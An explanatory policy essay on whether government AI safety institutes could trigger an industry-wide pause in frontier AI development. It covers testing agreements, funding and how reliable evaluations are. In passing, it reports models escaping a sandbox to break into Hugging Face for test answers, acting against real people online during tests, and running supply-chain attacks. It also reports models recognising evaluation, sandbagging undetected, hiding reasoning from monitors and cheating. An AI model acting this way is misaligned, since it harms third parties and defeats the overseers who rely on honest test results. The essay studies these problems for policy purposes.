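# Government AI safety institutes as neutral triggers for an industry-wide pause

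## What it would mean for a government institute to trigger a pause

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests what the most capable AI models can do and reports the results to its government. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced one in November 2023, and the European Commission created an office with overlapping tasks a few months later. The models come from frontier developers, the small group of companies that train AI at or near the highest level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Much of the institutes' work is pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model before its public release. Testers try to find out whether the model can do things like break into a computer network or help someone make a pathogen, and whether the developer's safeguards hold.

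A government institute would trigger an industry-wide pause by making a declaration, under a rule fixed beforehand, after which every frontier developer in a country, or in the world, would temporarily stop a named activity. Neither the British nor the American founders gave their institute the job of stopping anything.

The question became practical in 2026 for two reasons. First, AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. The end point of that trend is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. This might make losing control of such systems more likely, though Anthropic says it has not reached that point. Second, there was an accident during an internal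 OpenAI test of hacking ability. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* recounts, from OpenAI's statements, that the models being tested exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, having concluded that the test answers might be there.

### The three bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It succeeded the Frontier AI Taskforce and was called the AI Safety Institute until ministers renamed it in February 2025. It describes itself as a research organisation that tests leading AI systems before and after release and informs governments about the risks. The department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations will not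 certify any system as safe, and that it will not be responsible for release decisions.

Its American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the name used here throughout). The Associated Press reports in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which includes President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISI assesses models that developers share voluntarily. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader.

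The EU AI Office is a regulator that may also test models, unlike UK AISI and CAISI, which test models but do not regulate them. The European Commission created the Office by a decision of January 2024, within its directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, makes the Office the supervisor of general-purpose AI models.

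### Finding, decision and order

Discussions of an institute's "pause authority" often conflate three acts. A *finding* is a technical conclusion about a model or a risk, for example that a new model can take down a hospital's network unaided and that the developer's safeguards do not prevent it. A finding alone binds nobody. The *decision* to pause is a judgment that the danger outweighs the lost revenue, the lost research and the advantage other countries would gain. Test results alone cannot settle this, because two people can accept the same result and weigh these losses differently. The *order* is the legally binding instruction to stop, and it must come from someone with the power to issue it.

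In some industries, one agency does most of the work of identifying risks, deciding how to respond and ordering companies to act. The US road-safety regulator, which the Associated Press used as a comparison, crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets standards. For frontier AI in Britain and America, an institute makes findings, company executives make most of the decisions, and any order would have to come from elsewhere in government.

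Test results do little on their own, as OpenAI's Astra model illustrates. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez recounts that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

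A trigger gets around the gap by having developers decide in advance what would make them pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most developed version, which Felstead (2026) describes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Testers check each frontier model for abilities that could do serious harm. A developer whose model fails the test stops working on it, and the other developers, once told, stop work on similar models. Researchers then study the ability and look for ways to contain it, and work resumes when models meet safety thresholds set in advance. Under the binding versions of the scheme, developers don't have to deliberate about whether to stop after a failed test, because they agreed to do so when they signed up.

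An institute might order a pause on its own legal authority, or its finding might trigger an obligation already in a statute or contract. The second route requires much less of the institute but much more of everyone else, who must agree on the rule before they know whom it will affect. Anthropic, quoted by Felstead, says that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". An institute could adjudicate, but somebody would still have to specify what triggers the pause and what lifts it. The conditions for lifting it are easy to forget, but without them a developer would be agreeing to a stop of unknown length.

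### What stops, and for whom

A pause can cover training, internal use or release. A pause on training stops developers from creating a more capable model. A pause on internal use lets a developer keep a finished model but bars staff from using it, for instance for research on the next model. A pause on release keeps the model from customers but lets the developer continue using it internally.

Most public argument is about release, but pausing releases would address neither of the worries above. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, and one of the models involved had not yet been released. Companies also use AI to speed up research internally, with models that the public may not see for months. An institute that sees models only shortly before release is therefore badly placed to trigger the pauses that would matter most for these risks.

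The other variable is who has to stop. A measure can apply to one model, one company, every developer in a jurisdiction, or every developer in the world, and only the last two count as an industry-wide pause. The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 applied to only one company.

The related term "pacing" has spread since the summer. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean controlling when AI systems beyond a chosen level of capability get built, in one country or internationally. A pause is one blunt way to do this.

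The developers' own stops in 2026 were narrower than the headlines about them suggest:

- In August OpenAI held back its biggest training run for a few weeks. Rodriguez gives the reason: Astra had proved extremely good at hacking, and the company wanted to tighten its security and run more tests.
- In September it delayed training of its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.
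- On November 30 Anthropic said that it had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic capabilities. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, stressed that no incident had prompted the delay.
- Anthropic also announced an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that "advances the frontier", before staff use it for research on making future models more capable. This is a small pause on internal use, and a rare example of one.

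UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic's smaller-scale internal research continues during the delay, and that Amodei will extend the delay if security progress by January does not satisfy him. He decides when the delay starts, whether its conditions have been met, and when it ends. OpenAI's stops had the same structure, and none of them required a rival to do anything.

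### Why a developer might want someone else to call it

Pausing alone puts a company at a disadvantage and may not even help. Rodriguez writes that each week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to go first, even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer. In 2025, OpenAI wrote in its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Lotz notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down would hurt them competitively. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. As evidence, he points to 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people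 signed the request, but no lab paused.

By July 2026, about 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had signed a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but they do not ask for a pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, emphasizes this distinction because people who disagree about whether to slow down now could all sign a request for the ability to do so. He also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Beyond the request itself, there seems to be little agreement. The Decoder reports that one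 signatory from Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because having a plan is better than panicking. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer that the labs design the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that companies admit outside evaluators with employee-like access, that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. He wrote that some of the coordination is legally difficult and will need government support. On November 30, OpenAI's leaders also called for shared safety standards, in *People must remain in control of the future*.

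The legal difficulty is antitrust law. A pact among competitors to stop developing and releasing products resembles an output restriction, which US courts ordinarily condemn under section 1 of the Sherman Act without hearing any justification. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, doubts that courts would accept safety as a defense, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves. A company that lost could owe treble damages. The features that make a pause effective (commitments, notification, verification, consequences for defectors) also help to prove that an agreement exists. Felstead thinks a pause would be easier to defend, though still risky, if each lab contracted separately with a common auditor who triggered the pauses. A statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would largely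 remove the problem, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy, but he doesn't expect one soon.

By the same reasoning, naming a government institute in a private pact would not fix the pact's problem, because companies that agreed to stop whenever UK AISI issued a warning would still have an agreement among themselves.

It is also unclear how much the developers want a pause rather than a slower pace. In June Anthropic said that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. By November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not get there first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that safe development is possible, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz, again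 as thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei does not say whether he would want a pause that included all the relevant parties. The answer matters because a trigger that binds all those parties would meet the objection that others would carry on, but no trigger would meet an objection to losing the benefits. In the second case, developers would obey only under compulsion.

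### The argument for a government institute

Suppose that a shared trigger is worth having. The case for giving the job to a government institute can be put like this:

- **P1:** Frontier developers will not pause for long unless they expect their rivals to stop too, so somebody outside the companies has to say when.
- **P2:** Whoever says when must have tested the models of several rivals, because a result about one company's model is weak grounds for stopping the rest.
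- **P3:** For the gravest misuse risks, such as weapons, the tester must be able to use classified knowledge.
- **P4:** The tester must not be selling models of its own.
- **P5:** The tester's findings must quickly reach someone with the power to compel.
- **P6:** A government institute meets P2 to P5 better than a developer, a private evaluator or an academic group does.
- **Conclusion:** If anybody is to trigger an industry-wide pause, a government institute is the best candidate.

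P3 has the firmest support. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in 2023 that only governments can run national-security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. This seems right for biological weapons. It seems much less relevant to loss of control, where the important evidence (training records and logs of what a model did inside the company) belongs to the developer, and a security clearance doesn't give evaluators access to it.

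P6 is where I'd expect most of the disagreement to fall, if "better" has to mean "by a wide margin".

Private evaluators such as METR also test several companies' models, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit their access and dispense with their evaluations. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have already narrowed the employee-like access they promised in order to protect trade secrets. An institute that depends on voluntary access agreements has the same weakness, so it has an advantage over METR only where the law requires companies to grant its requests.

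P4 and P5 are true but prove less than they seem to. A government that sells no models may still want its own country's companies to win. Closeness to power can also help or hurt an institute. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House, which might give their findings more weight or might mute them. The conclusion is also only comparative, so the best candidate may still not be good enough.

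### Seven conditions

What would be good enough follows from the three acts and from the reasons developers have for racing.

1. *Access.* A finding needs something to test. The institute must be able to examine every frontier developer's models, and early enough for the kind of pause in question; a pause on training calls for access before or during training.
2. *Evidence.* The results must support the claim that a whole industry should stop. This is a heavier claim than that one model needs better safeguards.
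3. *Authority.* Either the institute can issue an order itself, or a law or contract obliges somebody to act on its finding.
4. *Neutrality.* The institute must not favour one developer over another, or its own country's industry over foreign rivals. A company that suspects the referee has its old reason to keep racing.
5. *Permanence.* A rule fixed beforehand is a promise about later years, so the institute has to outlast the minister or president who set it up, with its expertise intact.
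6. *Independence.* Elected and appointed officials must not be able to suppress, delay, ignore or reverse a finding that they dislike. Neutrality concerns the companies and countries under test; independence concerns the institute's own masters.
7. *Reach.* The pause must bind every developer that could take the lead while the others stand still, including those abroad.

An institute can rely on others to meet some of these conditions. Another department may hold the authority, and several institutes acting together might have a reach that none has alone. Other conditions conflict. Developers who willingly hand over models to a research body may become less willing once a bad result can halt their work, so more authority could mean less access unless the law requires developers both to provide access and to obey a halt. An institute that moves closer to ministers to gain authority may lose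 independence. And an institute that met every condition except reach would stop only the companies it could bind, leaving the others to take the lead.

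## What the institutes can see: testing agreements, staff and money

UK AISI and CAISI can test an unreleased model only when its developer chooses to share it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the British institute has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. CAISI also lacks this power, but the EU AI Office can legally demand access.

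### How a voluntary access agreement works

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024, each a memorandum of understanding with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. Such a memorandum records what the two parties intend to do. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted these voluntary memorandums, which carried no penalties, with a California bill then awaiting the governor's signature that would have penalized violations.

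The institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), outlined the terms in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would receive major new models before and after their public release and, working closely with its British counterpart, would suggest safety improvements to the companies. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic said it had already shared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the British institute for testing before the model's launch in June 2024.

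In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI plan, so the terms can change with the government. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the same announcement.

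A round of testing goes roughly like this:

1. A developer signs an agreement with the institute or with the government department above it.
2. Some time before release, the developer gives the testers access to a model. CAISI frequently receives versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses every request to write an attack shows how well it refuses, but its ability to attack stays unmeasured.
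3. The testers run their evaluations, in classified facilities if necessary, and experts from other agencies may join them. NIST's two announcements set no minimum time. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, thought that developers might accept a standard window of two or three weeks before general release.
4. The testers tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to fix. Other agencies hear about it through a government taskforce that CAISI runs. The public mostly learns what the developer puts in its system card, the document that accompanies a new model, because the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026.
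5. Either side can leave. NIST's announcements mention no notice period or other exit terms, and a developer hardly needs any, since it can just keep its next model to itself.

The public can check few of these terms. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website that detailed the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

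UK AISI works in much the same way but has gone further into research. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers deep access to their systems in 2025 so that they could attack the safeguards and help strengthen them. Google DeepMind signed a wider memorandum that December, which *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) presents as a partnership on foundational security and safety research. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* also promises British scientists priority access to the company's scientific models, so safety work is only part of the agreement.

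Developers agree to testing because skilled attackers can look for holes in their models before criminals do. Ball and Frazier add that no company wants to be in the headlines for skipping federal tests before a wave of cyberattacks, and that voluntary testing is the best way to avoid mandatory testing. These are good reasons to let an institute examine a model, but much weaker reasons to let it halt one. None of the agreements' published terms obliges a developer even to wait for the results.

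### The June 2026 order and the August framework

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 created a second route for testing and put other agencies in charge of it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which handles electronic intelligence) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Within 60 days they had to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, including a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer:

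- ask the government whether a model under development crosses the threshold;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The director of the NSA decides which models are covered. The three agencies must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI. The lobbying firm BGR notes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that even this consultation was an addition to the May draft. Transformer says CAISI will reportedly play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, but the order does not guarantee that role, so it would depend on the agencies in charge.

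The May draft gave the government a window of up to 90 days, and BGR says that some industry officials wanted 14. Trump rejected that draft out of concern that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). He then signed a version with a 30-day window. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft would have made the vetting mandatory.

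The order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would apparently still be taking part. But the period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, so testers could see it earlier than "30 days before release" suggests.

The Brennan Center found no answer in the order to what happens if the time runs out before the tests are finished, or if the government and the developer disagree about a fix. According to the Center, a developer could apparently release the model anyway, at the risk of legal and financial retaliation. The order bars using this section to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models, so the government would need a separate legal basis to order a developer to stop after a bad result under the framework.

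The agencies met their deadline of August 1. On August 3 the White House confirmed that the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The withheld details included the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials planned to discuss the framework with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House had still not published it.

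Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing a test of hacking ability would help developers train for it and might give attackers ideas. But a company that stopped because of a classified threshold could not check whether its competitors' models were held to the same threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the related problem that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors.

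The framework is also narrow. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments. A model that could help build a pathogen, or run most of a company's AI research, would be covered only if it was also good enough at hacking. Perhaps few such models would go untested, since these abilities tend to improve together. But the testers would still have evidence about hacking when the case for a pause on training might depend on something else.

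### When developers withheld models

Institutes can lose access quickly, as UK AISI did in September 2026. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without letting the institute test it first, although it had given access to similar bodies in the United States. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee chair that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access. He did not give a reason, and a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, says Anthropic gave the institute none.

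The problem spread three weeks later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22. According to ITPro, Politico's sources said that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold their new models from the British until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

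The block was not total. A government spokesperson said in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release at the start of the month. That would fit a rule that lets the British test after the Americans if there is time. Neither company had confirmed the request to ITPro when it published, and ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

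By October the institute had regained access to the latest models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the newest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not name all the others. Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

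This seems a serious problem for a British trigger in particular. The developers were willing to share models in the past, and at least some of the September refusals appear to have been made at their own government's request. UK AISI therefore needs consent from both the developers and the US government, which could withdraw its consent just when a British finding was about to become expensive for American companies.

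Voluntary testing is harder to refuse in the United States. The September reports describe American testers as getting the first look, and the Brennan Center points out that developers know the administration can retaliate if they displease it. But that threat is an uncertain way to secure access, because a developer that fears how the government will use its power has a reason to show it less. Tom's Hardware quotes an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who fears that the government could use its say over trusted partners against companies it is in conflict with.

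### Training, internal use and developers outside the agreements

Even when every developer cooperates, the agreements mostly cover finished models, whose training is usually over. To trigger a pause on training, an institute would need to know when a large run starts, how much computing power it uses, and what the model can do at intervals during training. NIST's announcements contain no commitment to provide this information.

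There are two partial exceptions. Some of CAISI's 40-odd evaluations covered advanced models that were still unreleased in May 2026. The June order also invites developers to ask about models "under development". In both cases the developer decides which model to show and when, so an institute could not use either route to follow a run that the developer preferred not to disclose.

Internal use, which can begin months before release, is even harder to observe. UK AISI worries about it. In a letter that the government published on November 30, 2026, the institute told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that companies' growing use of AI to build their next models had brought recursive self-improvement much closer, according to Reuters (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times). The institute believed, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities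 could grow faster than people's ability to control them.

The British government seems to learn what is happening inside the companies partly by telephone. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* recounts that Prime Minister Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and pressed them on what they were seeing in their research. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. Executives may answer such questions honestly, but a phone call doesn't give testers any logs to examine.

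MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in their inquiry *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They list ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including no statutory power to access models, insufficient controls on training and internal deployment, and no mandatory incident reporting. They warn that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or disclosure when something goes wrong. In August, Narayan had defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

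Some developers have not signed agreements. NIST's two announcements name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta or any Chinese developer. Testers can partly get around this with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. CAISI's duties include evaluating foreign models, and the committee observes that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight ones. Testers need no agreement to evaluate these models, but they can start only after publication, when copies are already in circulation and a pause on release cannot recall them.

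### Money, people and computing power

Reports differ on how far the British institute outspends the American one, apparently because they count CAISI's funding differently. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's budget at about $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million and says UK AISI has almost six times as much. The $15 million consists of the same $10 million in appropriations plus half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

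Both reports imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million (eight times $10 million, or six times $15 million). The ratio of eight is the better long-run guide because the loan will end.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular annual budget | About $10 million | About $80 million (implied by the ratio) | November 2026, WSOC-TV |
| Budget including the loan | About $15 million | Just under $90 million (implied by the ratio) | Mid-2026, Transformer |
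| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISI's | Mid-2026, Transformer |
| Computing power | Not stated | Not stated | Neither report gives a figure |

If Transformer's ratios are right, UK AISI has somewhat less than twice as much money per employee as CAISI. That could pay for more computing power, higher salaries or outside research, but the ratios don't show which. Testers need computing power because they must run large models many times to find out what the models can do. An institute that lacks it has to borrow it from other agencies or from the developer whose model it is testing.

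CAISI can draw on more expertise than its $10 million budget suggests, because it chairs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it set up in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, with the NSA, CISA and ten national laboratories among the participants. By May 2026 participants came from more than 10 agencies. They contribute specialist knowledge and technical infrastructure, develop tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments in areas such as nuclear, biological and cyber security. That help depends on the other agencies having people to spare. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan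 Center.

Neither institute seems to be short of talent. Transformer reports that CAISI's technical staff has a reputation as one of the strongest in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with attracting top technical people despite paying less than the private sector. But the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This is only modest evidence that CAISI is less capable, since its testers may report findings that are classified or that a company chooses not to publish.

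CAISI's 40 evaluations average about two a month, counting from the agreements of August 2024. That pace might be enough to test major releases. But following training at five companies would require staff assigned to each company all year. CAISI's regular budget, split equally among the five, would provide $2 million per company and leave nothing for other work.

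## Whether test results can justify stopping every developer

Suppose that an institute gets a new model in time, tests it, and finds that it can do something alarming. That finding concerns one model, and getting from there to an industry-wide pause takes five premises:

1. The result is valid, so the model really has the ability or tendency that the test seems to reveal.
2. Outside the test, that ability or tendency would cause severe harm.
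3. Rival developers have models that can do the same, or soon will.
4. Narrower measures, such as withholding the one model, would not do.
5. Stopping training, as well as release, would reduce the harm.

If all five hold, every frontier developer should stop training for a while. A pause on release alone needs only the first four.

UK AISI's results are the obvious ones to use in asking whether test results can justify stopping every developer, because the institute publishes its test designs and caveats. The institute itself does not conclude that they can. In December 2025, its parent department, DSIT, announced the institute's first report on AI trends in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which described the report as "not intended to make policy recommendations".

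### Whether the result is valid

UK AISI measures models' hacking ability in two ways. Its narrow tasks require a model to find and exploit a weakness in one prepared system. Its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, require the model to chain many steps together. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it.

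Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026). Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

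Ten attempts is a small sample. The 95% interval for 3 successes in 10 runs from about 7% to 65%. Its lower end is the true success rate *p* at which a model would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}=0.025$$

This gives a lower end of *p* ≈ 0.067. The upper end is the rate at which a model would get three or fewer successes 2.5% of the time. For 6 of 10, the same method gives about 26% to 88%, which overlaps a lot with the first interval. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would come out at least this far ahead by chance about 18% of the time (by Fisher's exact test), so these runs are only weak evidence that it improved.

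The imprecision hardly matters for some purposes, because an attacker can try again. Even at a true success rate of 7%, ten attempts would give roughly an even chance of at least one success. So 3 successes in 10 attempts is good evidence that the model can take over a network like this one, even though it is a poor estimate of how often the model would succeed.

By December, luck was no longer a plausible explanation for the best results. UK AISI had built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs (interval 74% to 100%) and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The security company Irregular also found an improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average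 success rates on its long attack scenarios of 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for Sol.

But these intervals account only for random variation between runs. A misconfigured router in Zero Energy gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended, and more runs would not have corrected for that.

It is harder to establish what a model tends to do than what it can do. In July 2026 UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its own research systems. According to its *Incident Report*, staff found that some of the agents under test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the open internet. The institute had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. Two of the actions came from 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs, and the other 17 came from 9 of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the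 worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

In September the institute published a simulation of this kind of behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people will install) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. If each model had 48 runs, the smallest equal number that fits the Astra and Sol percentages, the confidence intervals would be about 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol, so the difference would probably not be due to chance.

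A similar test by OpenAI ranked the two models in the opposite order. The test, which draws on the Hugging Face incident, gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both testers could be right, since their scenarios differ and small differences seem to matter. In UK AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission, got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval. When the institute rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

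Two testers agree that Astra is a much better hacker than Sol but disagree about which is more likely to overstep. A developer facing a pause over its model's behaviour could therefore cite a contrary result of its own. OpenAI concedes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, which is a good reason not to treat the reassuring test as decisive.

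### What tests miss and what they exaggerate

Evaluators use the term under-elicitation for a test's failure to bring out what a model can do. One common cause is a low limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. UK AISI limits its narrow tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates their ability. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once the limit was removed. The ranges allow 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

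Refusals can also make a test result uncertain. OpenAI asks its models 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons, and treats 80%, the score of an expert consensus, as a warning line. Astra scored 63%, but it declined to answer many questions fully. When OpenAI counted those as correct to get an upper bound, the score rose to 90%. The difference is 16 questions, so whether Astra crosses the warning line depends on how its refusals are scored. OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform on a test without its monitors detecting it.

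When testers fail to draw out a model's full capabilities, the model looks weaker than it is. An institute therefore can't treat a reassuring result as clearance, and a developer can't cite under-elicitation to dispute an alarming one.

Test results can understate or overstate how dangerous a model is if the model recognises that it is being tested. It might behave well because it suspects a test, or it might do things it would not do to real people because it thinks the situation is a game. UK AISI named test recognition as the main limitation of its supply-chain result, and the news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, another evaluator, found signs that Astra knew it was under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. After the July incident, UK AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

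Reading a model's written reasoning used to help evaluators tell whether it suspected a test, but this is becoming less dependable. OpenAI checked how well models obey instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of about a thousand tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. A model with that much control might also leave its suspicions out of its reasoning. On long simulated attacks, UK AISI also failed to receive up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning that it expected from OpenAI's interface.

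Cheating can inflate a score, because a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut gets credit for an ability it hasn't demonstrated. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

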